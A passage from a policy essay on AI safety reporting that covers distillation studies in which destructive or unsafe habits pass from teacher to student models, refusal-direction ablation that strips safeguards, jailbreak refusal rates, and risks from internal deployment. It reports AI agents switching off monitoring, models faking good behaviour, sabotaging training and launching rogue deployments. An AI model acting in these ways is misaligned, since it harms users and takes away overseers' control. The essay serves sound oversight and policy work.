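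They also tried the method on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they instead used a set of chemistry questions that test for dangerous knowledge but are too innocuous to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send.

GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the original questions correctly, compared with 55 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three complied with fewer than 15 per cent. The knowledge scores alone would not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and the compliance rates alone would not show that o1 would be more useful than Gemini 1.5 Pro to someone who stole its weights.

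The exercise illustrates the argument better than it measures the risk, because chemistry questions are a rough substitute for a real test of an unguarded model, and Bowen and colleagues admit that their thresholds for sorting the models were arbitrary. The paper behind the post, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), also calls for tests of how easily someone can get around the safeguards. These would cover jailbreaks, fine-tuning services that let customers retrain a model, and the extra risks of open weights.

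In 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. Tests of the underlying model's skill in biology or hacking are relevant to both products, but a refusal rate measured on one is weak evidence about the other. Readers also need to know how hard the stricter safeguards are to jailbreak, since a user who succeeds gets something close to the less restricted product. A capability-transfer report could give the shared capability results once, the safeguard results for each product, and the rules on who may use each.

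### What a student learns from its teacher

Safeguards change the behaviour of a single model, but distillation involves two. A developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Large companies do this routinely to make cheaper products. For example, Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

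A developer can try to avoid passing a teacher model's faults to a student model by training the student only on the teacher's harmless outputs. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether this works in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 150 tasks where the right response was to delete something, which gave them a teacher with a habit of deleting things.

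The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as reading files and generating reports. Dang and colleagues discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns, including "delete", "purge" and "wipe". This left 64 to 245 plans, depending on the training run. The researchers trained a student, a fresh copy of the same Llama model, on only these plans.

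Finally, they gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. The student could choose a destructive action or a milder one, such as archiving the file or flagging it for review. They repeated the whole process with three training seeds (the random starting numbers for a run) and tested each resulting student five times.

They also trained two kinds of control student. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the deletion-prone teacher, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible counterpart. This second control shows how much of the effect comes from the format of the training data rather than from the habit of deleting.

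| Model | Destructive action first, single turn | Destructive action first, several turns | Episodes ending in irreversible destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the single-turn test, the student of the deletion-prone teacher chose destruction 34.3 percentage points more often than the original Llama. Some of that increase did not come from the teacher's habit, because the control students became more destructive too. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the short training plans, which taught all the students to commit to an action immediately, and that action was sometimes destructive.

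In the multi-turn test, the models could look things up before acting, and the environment carried out their commands. The controls behaved much like the original model, but the student of the deletion-prone teacher still chose a destructive action first 20.0 points more often than the student of the reversible-action teacher. This difference is the better estimate of how much the habit itself passed through the filter.

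The results behind the average varied widely. In the single-turn test, the three training seeds produced students that chose destruction in 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent of trials. The true average effect is therefore uncertain, and even an accurate average would be a poor guide to how a particular student behaves. A developer that tests one student and sells another trained by the same recipe may be selling a much more dangerous model, so the report would have to cover the exact model on sale.

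The effect also appeared in larger models. With Qwen models as both teacher and student, the rate rose from 3.8 to 33.1 per cent at 14 billion parameters and from 6.6 to 22.8 per cent at 32 billion. These models are still small, and Dang and colleagues deliberately gave the teachers a strong fault. In a more realistic benchmark, they tried to pass on a preference for unsafe file permissions, but the student showed it first in only 2 of 26 tasks, and they don't base their claim on that result. Students also mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything.

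Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the problem. The student scored 65.7 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 68.4 per cent for the original Llama. It matched the original on a set of science questions and did slightly better at school mathematics. A customer comparing those scores would have had no reason to deny the student access to important files.

### Measuring how much transfers

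König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, asked how a student model's fault grows as its teacher gets worse. A chat model's tendency to refuse depends largely on one direction in its internal activity, which they found by comparing the model's average activity on harmful and harmless prompts. Subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model is running suppresses refusals, and a larger multiple suppresses more, so they could weaken a teacher's safeguards by degrees.

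Each weakened teacher answered harmless prompts from a pool of 1,000, and a student learned from those answers. A control student learned from the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts. König and colleagues then sent every model 100 harmful requests. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, decided which responses were unsafe, and the share of unsafe responses is the attack success rate, A. They define the transfer ratio, τ, as:

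τ = (A of the student − A of the control student) / (A of the weakened teacher − A of the unaltered teacher)

A ratio τ of 0 means none of the teacher's deterioration reached the student, and 1 means all of it did. With the strongest weakening, the teacher based on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4 to 92 per cent. Its student reached 60 per cent and the control student 6, so τ = (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or about 0.61. For Llama-2-7B, τ was (33 − 2)/(97 − 1), or about 0.32, though about a fifth of that teacher's outputs were garbled.

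The two families also differed in how the student's rate of unsafe responses rose with the teacher's. When the Llama teacher responded unsafely to 45 per cent of the requests, its student did so for only 5 per cent, barely more than the control. Once the teacher reached 94 per cent, the student's rate jumped to 25 per cent. Qwen had no such threshold, and its student's rate was already double the control's when the teacher's was 23 per cent. A developer therefore can't measure the ratio in one model family and apply it to another.

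The ratio is meaningless when the teacher changes only slightly. With the mildest weakening, the Qwen teacher gave one more unsafe response than before and its student gave one more than the control, so τ = 1, or complete transfer. The study also covers only two small models and a single round of distillation. König and colleagues did not check whether a random disturbance of the teacher would have a similar effect.

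A developer could rarely calculate τ for a real product, because that would require a second teacher without the fault and a second student trained from that teacher. It can instead publish the failure rates of the teacher and the student on the same test, though readers then can't tell how much of any difference came from the distillation.

In these two experiments, the student inherits faults. Students can also lose good properties, as *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) argues from a review of earlier work. One study found that distilled programming models kept their ordinary accuracy, but that attacks could reduce their performance by up to 285 per cent more than their teachers'. Other researchers have found that distillation doesn't automatically preserve resistance to attack, reliable confidence or the boundary between proper and excessive refusal.

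### Why clean training data is not enough

Inspecting the data before training, as developers can reasonably say they did, didn't help in Dang and colleagues' experiment, even when the inspection went further than a keyword filter. They had a second AI model read each plan that survived the filter and reject anything that even hinted at destruction. In a check, this auditor caught all five destructive plans that contained none of the filtered words and passed all three harmless ones. It then found only one bad plan among 1,200. After they removed that plan and retrained the students, the students chose destruction in 41.8 per cent of trials on average, up from 35.5 per cent. Given the variation between seeds, the increase may be chance, but there was clearly no improvement.

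The filtering itself may pass the signal to the student. It removed 84, 39 and 68 per cent of the deletion-prone teachers' plans in the three runs, but almost none of the control teachers', so the surviving plans covered only some of the original prompts. Even if every surviving plan is harmless on its own, the pattern of missing prompts could still influence the student, and an auditor who reads plans one at a time can't see that pattern.

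This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect persisted in the larger models, where the filter kept most of the data. Training on a teacher's text may instead pull the student's parameters towards the teacher's, and this similarity may lead the models to share behaviors that don't appear in the text. Dang and colleagues could not determine which explanation is right.

Filtering is still worthwhile, since a student that learns from openly harmful examples would presumably behave worse. But filtering is a precaution, and describing it doesn't show readers how the student behaves. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks. An auditor could run these tests without knowing how the fault passed from teacher to student.

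### The nearest existing rules

New York adopted a rule for distilled models and then dropped it. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. The definition also covered any model distilled from one of these for more than $5 million in computing, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the same two-part definition in the Act that Governor Hochul signed.

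The amendment to New York's RAISE Act removed the distilled-model rule. Hochul signed the revised text on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the earlier article and defines a frontier model by training computation alone. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the new definition matches California's.

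Later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold, so a company that shrinks a frontier model and retrains what is left might still have a frontier model. But a small separate model trained on the frontier model's answers may fall far below the 10^26 threshold, in which case its developer would not have to publish a transparency report on it.

The abandoned rule also had gaps. An early New York State Senate version of the bill defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Dang and colleagues found their largest effect when teacher and student were the same size, a case that definition would have missed. The Act also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, so a start-up could have distilled one without having to report it. New York could still return to the subject, since the new oversight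 office may impose additional reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster.

New York's old rule treated a student model as dangerous because its teacher was. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU AI Act, takes nearly the opposite approach. It lets a developer meet fewer requirements by arguing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, Kodama and Chen explain that the developer need not hire an outside evaluator for such a model.

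This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive work on a minor update. But much then depends on the comparison between the two models, and the developer has an interest in finding them alike. If the comparison relied on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the student model that Dang and colleagues trained would look no more dangerous than the original Llama. The difference would appear if the developer also tested how both models handled ambiguous tasks with real files.

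Wang's proposed Distillation Loss Statement is closest in form to a capability-transfer report. It would be a short addition to a research paper on a distilled model, covering eight items:

- the student's intended use;
- the main score its developer uses to claim success;
- other capabilities of the teacher that matter for that use;
- how the developer tried to preserve them;
- the difficult cases it used to test them;
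- losses that it observed or did not measure;
- losses it accepts, or changes it intended, and why;
- what users should conclude.

Wang's statement would make developers admit what they had not measured, but it focuses mainly on good properties that a student has lost. A student that keeps its teacher's ability to help with a biological weapon has lost nothing in Wang's sense. Readers concerned with safety would still want to know about that ability, and about inherited faults such as the tendency to delete files.

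### A sample report

Suppose a developer sells an expensive model called Heron and distils it into a cheaper one called Heron Lite. Everything in this one-page capability-transfer report is invented.

**Capability-transfer report: Heron Lite**

- Deployed model: Heron Lite, build 1.4, on sale from 1 March.
- Teacher: Heron, build 3.0, whose answers make up most of Lite's fine-tuning data.
- Tested versions: the exact builds on sale. For the test without safeguards, we used copies of each model that we trained not to refuse.
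- Data checks: a keyword filter and an AI auditor. We do not offer these as evidence of how Lite behaves.

| Test | Heron | Heron Lite | Did the property transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks solved | 80% | 76% | Yes |
| Science questions answered correctly | 84% | 80% | Yes |
| Dangerous biology problems solved, without safeguards | 62% | 56% | Mostly |
| Direct harmful requests refused | 99% | 98% | Yes |
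| Harmful requests refused despite a jailbreak | 94% | 71% | No |
| Irreversible action chosen when a milder one would do | 2% | 11% | No, worse |
| Attempts to deceive an overseer | 1% | Not tested | Unknown |

- Conclusion: Heron's results on jailbreaks and irreversible actions do not apply to Lite. Customers should require human approval before Lite deletes anything.

A system card limited to benchmark scores would show only the first two rows. The developer could truthfully advertise that Lite keeps 95 per cent of Heron's performance. Even if the card also included the refusal rate for direct requests, Lite would look almost as safe as its teacher.

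Combining the biology and jailbreak results shows the gap. Suppose a jailbroken model solves dangerous biology problems as often as the version without safeguards, and that jailbreak success and biology accuracy are independent. A jailbreaker would then get a correct answer in about 4 per cent of attempts on Heron (0.06 × 0.62) and about 16 per cent on Lite (0.29 × 0.56). Lite scores slightly lower than Heron on biology but would give this attacker useful help about four times as often.

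The "not tested" entry is useful too, because readers don't have to guess whether the developer is hiding a bad result. A full report would also give the number of trials. With 500 jailbreak attempts, for example, the 71 per cent refusal rate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

Regulators could stop developers from publishing only the top of this table. In the United States, an advertisement that describes a prescription drug's benefits generally must also describe its main risks. A similar rule for AI would require any developer that advertises how much of a teacher's performance a student keeps to publish the matching safety results. Outsiders could easily spot a breach, because the advertisement would be public and the safety results would be missing.

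### Distillation without permission

Some developers distil a rival's model without permission, and they won't volunteer a report about it. Toner cites Anthropic, which said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic judged these to be attempts at distillation. OpenAI and Google have published similar complaints. Such distillation breaks the American companies' terms of service, so a developer that named the model it had distilled would be admitting to a breach of contract.

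The teacher's developer can't supply the missing information. Anthropic may detect suspicious accounts, but it can't see how the other company used the answers or what else went into training the student. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but says public information doesn't show how much distillation helps them. She doubts that it is the main reason they keep up.

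A capability-transfer rule that applied only to developers who admit to distilling would therefore burden honest developers most. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the safety tests for every model, distilled or not, and treating the teacher model's name as extra information. If the student model's weights are public, outsiders can run many of the tests themselves, as Cohere did with Alibaba's Qwen model.

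Hidden faults may be less of a problem here than in ordinary distillation. Earlier research summarised by Dang and colleagues found that hidden traits pass mainly between models with the same base, and a rival's student usually has a different base from its teacher. When Dang and colleagues used a Llama teacher and Qwen students, the average effect was only 9.3 points, and one of the three students was much less destructive than the original Qwen model. But a company that collects millions of useful answers from Claude will presumably collect few examples of Claude refusing a dangerous request, so its student could gain much of the capability without the safeguards.

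### Secrets, cost and the choice of tests

Developers could object that a report on how they made a model would give away trade secrets. Toner lists the most important secrets as model weights, training methods, training data and chip designs. She points out that these overlap very little with safety test results, which governments and the public have a strong interest in seeing.

The description of the teacher is more sensitive than the results. Disclosing how much of the training data came from Heron, or how the developer selected it, could help a competitor copy the training method. If the teacher is a model used only inside the company, naming it also reveals that it exists. But readers can learn a lot without these details. They need to know that a teacher exists, whether its test results are supposed to apply to the student, and how the two compare. The developer could give a regulator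 the rest in confidence.

Small developers may worry more about the cost. Dang and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their experiments would take about 24 hours on a single high-end chip, or less than $50 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Tests that need biologists or skilled human attackers are far more expensive, and so are automated tests of much larger models. Wang suggests making the report proportionate to the use, so that a narrow, low-risk product would need only a few lines. New York's old $5 million threshold was another way to spare small companies, but a student model that costs almost nothing to train can still inherit hidden faults.

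There is also no agreed set of tests. Wang would have every developer answer the same questions but choose its own measurements and acceptable losses, because a change that is harmless in a creative-writing assistant could be serious in a medical one. This is realistic, but it makes reports hard to compare and lets a developer pick the tests its student model does best on.

A simple default would reduce that freedom. The developer would repeat on the student every safety test it had published for the teacher, and explain any omissions. It would have chosen those tests before it knew how the student would do. Readers could also compare the two models' results on the same test, which is more informative than a single score on an unfamiliar one.

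Under the default, every test a developer publishes for a teacher would commit it to testing each later student in the same way. A company that releases a new small model every few weeks might respond by publishing fewer tests for its large ones. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a minimum list of tests for both, but it would then have to choose the tests itself and replace them as models learned to pass them.

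## Reporting on models used only inside the company

A capability-transfer report would describe a model that customers can buy, but developers also use models internally, often for weeks or months before release and sometimes with no release planned. If a report is due only on launch day, outsiders learn about these models late or not at all.

### What happens before launch

Testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) argues that a powerful model can endanger the public without being released. Spies can steal its weights, an employee can misuse it, or the model may pursue goals its developer never intended, for example by sabotaging research. Ending internal use would remove some of these dangers, but spies could still steal the weights for as long as the company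 stores them.

Internal models often have more access and fewer safeguards than public ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that internal models can often reach the company's training systems, safety tests and security controls. Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's filters. A model that helps build its successor could corrupt the successor's training data or the tests that should catch the problem.

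The time between the start of internal use and release has varied. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before launch, though OpenAI may have used it for longer. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

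Developers may start to wait longer before releasing models, because a company whose model speeds up AI research has a reason to keep it from competitors. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous, and some may have wanted to pressure their employers to slow down. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's unreleased models had already attacked Hugging Face during a test.

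SB 53 requires confidential summaries of the risk from using models internally, but developers decide most of what goes into them. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed what such reports should contain.

### Fifteen questions for developers

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it does AI research, generates training data, evaluates other models or maintains the company's core systems, even if the public can also use it. The paper's disclosure list has 15 questions in four groups.

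| Group | What the developer would report | What the public would see | What regulators or trusted evaluators would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and differ in ability; scores on tests of AI research skill; the share of internal computing they use | General summaries; model families after a short delay | Model families at once; detailed computing figures |
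| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | A general list of uses | Specific pipelines and degree of autonomy |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Alignment methods; a general or redacted account of safeguards | Details of monitors and classifiers |
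| Governance | Forbidden uses; rules for staff; responses to worrying behaviour; how the company reviews its practices; who has access | A general summary | Details of staff access and audits |

For now, Charnock and colleagues let developers make the final decision about what to make public and what to keep confidential. This is a weakness, because a company could classify every awkward answer as sensitive.

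They would begin with four questions that they think offer large benefits and few drawbacks. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and how would it respond? How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public models? What safeguards do the internal models have? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? The last question may be the most revealing, because an unreviewed change can introduce an error or deliberate sabotage into the next model.

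### A safety case for internal use

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation. They ask for an argument as well as facts. The developer would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that internal use is acceptably safe. It would cover both models that misbehave on their own and employees who misuse, steal or tamper with a model. In each case the developer would examine three risk factors:

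- Means: whether the model or employee is able to cause the harm without detection. Evidence includes scores on hacking and research tests, the share of the company's own engineering tasks that the model can do, and how much of its reasoning people can read.
- Motive: whether the model or employee is inclined to cause harm. Evidence includes "honeypot" tests, in which a model seems to have an unmonitored chance to misbehave, and records of staff breaking security rules.
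- Opportunity: whether the company's controls would stop them. Evidence includes the model's permissions, the share of known bad actions that monitors catch, and the number of people who can use versions with weaker safeguards.

Delaney and colleagues expect that as models improve, it will become harder to argue that they lack the means to cause harm. They think a model's motive will probably matter most in the long run, although it is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

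A developer would also have to present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion and explain any missing evidence. Having to explain makes it harder for a developer to hide a result by claiming it never ran the test, as developers can in Dye's model. The developer could publish a summary of the risks from misbehaving models, but would send the material on employees to the regulator in a confidential annex, because a detailed account of access controls would help a malicious insider.

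The reports would cover any internal model that is riskier than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If any of the three risk factors has got worse since the last report, the developer would have 14 days to send an update. Otherwise it would report every three months, in case many small changes had added up.

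Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting after every significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Under both proposals the developer decides whether a change is big enough to report, so it has a motive to conclude that nothing important has changed. Delaney and colleagues also judge internal use by the risk it adds to that of publicly available AI, so the same internal model will look safer as public models become more dangerous.

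### Launch day or a fixed calendar

Some critics of requiring safety reports on launch day think the rule makes the reports worse. Companies are usually in a great hurry to release a model, so they press staff hard to finish anything that delays it. Safety researchers then rush the work and use their time badly. If they refuse to rush, the launch slips, and a company unwilling to accept the delay can use the model only internally, where the requirement does not apply. A launch-day rule also implies that a model is harmless until its release.

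These critics would prefer a public report every quarter, or within about a month of each release. The quarterly report would also have to cover an internal model if it was much more capable than the public ones and the company had used it for longer than a set period. Regulators could limit this duty to models above some absolute level of capability, and let the company wait a few months before publishing.

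Most of them would not make the report due on the first day of internal use. That deadline would make the rush even worse, and companies retrain and redeploy internal models so often that there may be no clear first day. Companies would also resist revealing every unreleased model.

If reports are due on fixed dates, a developer can start using or selling a model before anyone outside the company has seen its results. Until the next report, readers have only an older model's results. That is tolerable if progress is gradual and each company's safeguards are already strong enough for the models it might train in the next six months. If AI systems speed up research so much that six months of progress takes one month, that six-month margin shrinks to one month, which is too short for quarterly reports.

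Launch-day reports still have an advantage for customers, who can read them before relying on the model. California requires both these reports and quarterly summaries, but keeps the summaries confidential.

### Claude Mythos Preview under each rule

Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of reporting rule matters. The table assumes that Anthropic recognised on 24 February that the model was significantly riskier than its public ones, and that quarterly reports are due on the last day of March, June, September and December. It also includes the rule in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks.

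| Rule | Latest date for the report | Days after internal use began | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS proposal: update within 14 days | 10 March | 14 | Regulator |
| Anthropic's policy: analysis within 30 days | 26 March | 30 | Public |
| Quarterly report on models in use for at least 30 days | 31 March | 35 | Public |
| Report due at release | 7 April | 42 | Public |
| Quarterly report with a three-month delay | 30 June | 126 | Public |

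The plain quarterly rule requires a report only a week earlier than the launch-day rule, and the delayed version is 12 weeks slower. The launch-day date also assumes that giving a few partners access counts as a release. Anthropic had no plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, so a rule that counted only general releases might never have required a report.

If Anthropic had not shared the model with anyone, the launch-day report would never have come due, but the other four dates would be the same. The company has since disclosed another such model, which it calls Model 2. Its staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and Anthropic had no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to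 release.

The public learned about Model 2 on 14 August 2026 from Anthropic's second full Risk Report of the year, which covered the period to 15 July. If staff had begun using a model on 16 July, the next regular report to cover it might not have appeared until February 2027, seven months later. Only the 30-day rule could have led to earlier disclosure, and Anthropic decides whether that rule applies.

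### Whether reports would help rivals

Developers can object that competitors could learn what works from a candid report on internal use. If a company suddenly devotes much more of its computing to internal models, rivals can infer that those models have become useful for research, and may feel compelled to do the same. A list of tasks may reveal a use rivals had not thought of, and a note on model families may reveal a new training run long before the model is released. Evidence that a method works also makes it easier to raise money to pursue it. If the rules gave outside researchers access to the model itself, some of them might distil it.

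Suppose a rival has four research directions to try, each takes three months, and only one works. If it tries them in random order, it needs 7.5 months on average to find the one that works. If a report reveals the right direction at the start, the rival needs only three months, an average saving of 4.5 months.

Foreign states could also learn from these reports, including which company is most worth stealing from. METR concedes that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret provides some security. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving AI system might read the published report too. A careful company that reports fully could also help a reckless one that reports little, and a US state can't easily make a foreign laboratory report in return.

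Some supporters of disclosure reply that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that foreign intelligence services will find out about secret AI projects anyway. They compare these projects to the Manhattan Project, which American officials hid from Congress but failed to hide from the Soviet Union. The comparison is less convincing for rival American companies, which presumably spy on each other much less effectively than the Soviet Union spied on the United States.

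Regulators also have to consider the whole industry, since a rule would bind every company in their jurisdiction. If disclosure narrows the gap between competitors, all of them might spend less on safety. But it could also let legislators and the public respond to dangers that people in the industry already know about. Nobody seems to have measured how much such a report would speed up a rival, and the case for publishing detailed information depends heavily on the answer.

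### What delay, summaries and confidentiality lose

Delaying a report makes it less useful to rivals without removing any information from it. In the example, a three-month delay cuts the time the rival saves from an average of 4.5 months to 2.25, because by then the rival has a one in four chance of having found the right direction itself. But the public also learns of any danger three months later, when the company may have replaced the model. If the delay is long enough to protect a research lead, the warning may come too late for anyone to act on it.

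A company can publish its summaries on time and still hide a serious problem in an average. Suppose it makes 1,000 changes to its training code in a quarter. Human experts review all 900 routine changes but none of the 100 that affect how the next model learns its goals. The company can truthfully report that experts review 90 per cent of changes. Readers would need separate figures for the sensitive changes to notice the problem, and the company is more likely to regard those figures as a trade secret than the overall one.

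Confidential reports to a regulator can be both detailed and prompt, but nobody else can check them. Their usefulness is also limited by the agency's expertise and security. If the agency doesn't act on an alarming report, the public may never learn that the report existed.

Secrecy is probably best for details of monitors and access controls, which the public hardly needs. Neither secrecy nor a public summary works well for the basic fact that a company is using a model far more capable than anything it sells. That fact is hard to obscure in a summary, and it is useful to both rivals and voters.

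### What developers publish now

Anthropic's Risk Reports already meet part of both proposals because they cover the company's riskiest internal models. At a minimum, they must include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic starts using such a model between reports, it must later discuss whether that decision still seems reasonable.

The policy requires a new analysis for a public model that is significantly better at helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, but its rule for internal models does not mention those weapons, even though an employee could misuse an internal model to make one. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its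 bioweapon filters off*. Delaney and colleagues would have allowed Anthropic to report weaknesses in its defences against insiders only to a regulator.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It also described how it monitors internal use and reviews models before staff can use them, and included Claude's review of the risk assessment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. His praise depends on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it".

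Anthropic's earlier disclosures show how thin the evidence behind internal decisions can be. It allowed 24 hours for alignment tests before making Mythos Preview widely available to staff. It also disclosed that it had accidentally trained the model against its own written reasoning, and was unsure how much this had changed the model. Such training can make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic based its February judgment of Opus 4.6's research ability mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the formal tests had become too easy for the model.

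OpenAI has published less systematic information. Charnock and colleagues cite its descriptions of how it monitors internal coding agents for misalignment and how researchers used its Codex model to debug Codex's own training. The account of monitoring is useful, but OpenAI later admitted that agents inside the company could switch the monitoring off.

METR, an outside organization, made the most direct comparison of the companies' internal models. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the companies rather than any particular release. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments",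 groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not yet make such deployments very hard to shut down, but expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies could not veto METR's report, but they could redact their own information. METR kept its objections to redactions fairly limited and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. Four companies stayed to the end, but any participant could withdraw without METR telling the public, so readers can't tell whether others took part and left.

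## Outside checks under the European Code of Practice and Illinois's audit law

METR examined four companies' internal models in early 2026 because the companies agreed. In Europe and Illinois, large developers have less choice about outside checks. Companies that follow the European Union's Code of Practice have independent experts test each model and send a regulator a detailed report on it. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual audit, mainly to check whether a developer has obeyed the law and its own safety framework.

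### What European regulators receive

The EU AI Act's safety rules cover companies that deploy a general-purpose model in the EU after training it with at least 10^25 operations, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. This compute threshold is a tenth of California's. The Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral have signed its safety chapter, but Meta refused to sign.

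Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies. According to guidelines quoted by Kodama and Chen, companies in this position may face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. In the unravelling argument, buyers are supposed to treat silence as a warning, but here a regulator can do so on their behalf.

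Under the Code, a company sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts the model on the European market. It covers:

- how the developer trained the model, what the model can do and how the developer expects people to use it;
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and what would change its mind;
- the risks it identified, its test results and its safeguards;
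- any reports by outside evaluators, or the reason there are none.

For each important test, the developer must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of what the testers asked and how the model answered. This makes it harder to show only the most reassuring answers, although the AI Office has to trust the developer to choose at random. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report on time.

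The public is entitled to much less, because a company has to publish a summary of the report only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Most signatories will publish a system card anyway, partly because California requires a summary on launch day. But only the AI Office can compare the card with the full report.

The Code also requires independent evaluators to test each new model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. A company is also exempt if it searches properly and finds no qualified evaluators. According to Kodama and Chen, evaluators should have adequate access, which may include the model's private reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards, if security allows. The recommended minimum is 20 business days (four weeks) before release, compared with the three weeks METR had with GPT-5.

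### What Europe can do about a bad report

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or take it off the European market.

The EU can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to a model. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the limit would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. A fine that large could outweigh the benefit of lying to the regulator even if the company expected to be caught only one time in ten.

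The AI Office may never request a test's results if the company's report leaves the test out and nobody outside the company has heard of it. The Code's rules on incidents help a little. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and include an analysis of its root cause, whereas Illinois requires only the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies.

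### Who may audit in Illinois

Illinois was the third state to require safety reporting from large AI developers and the first to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law uses nearly the same definitions as SB 53 and copies many of its duties, but gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

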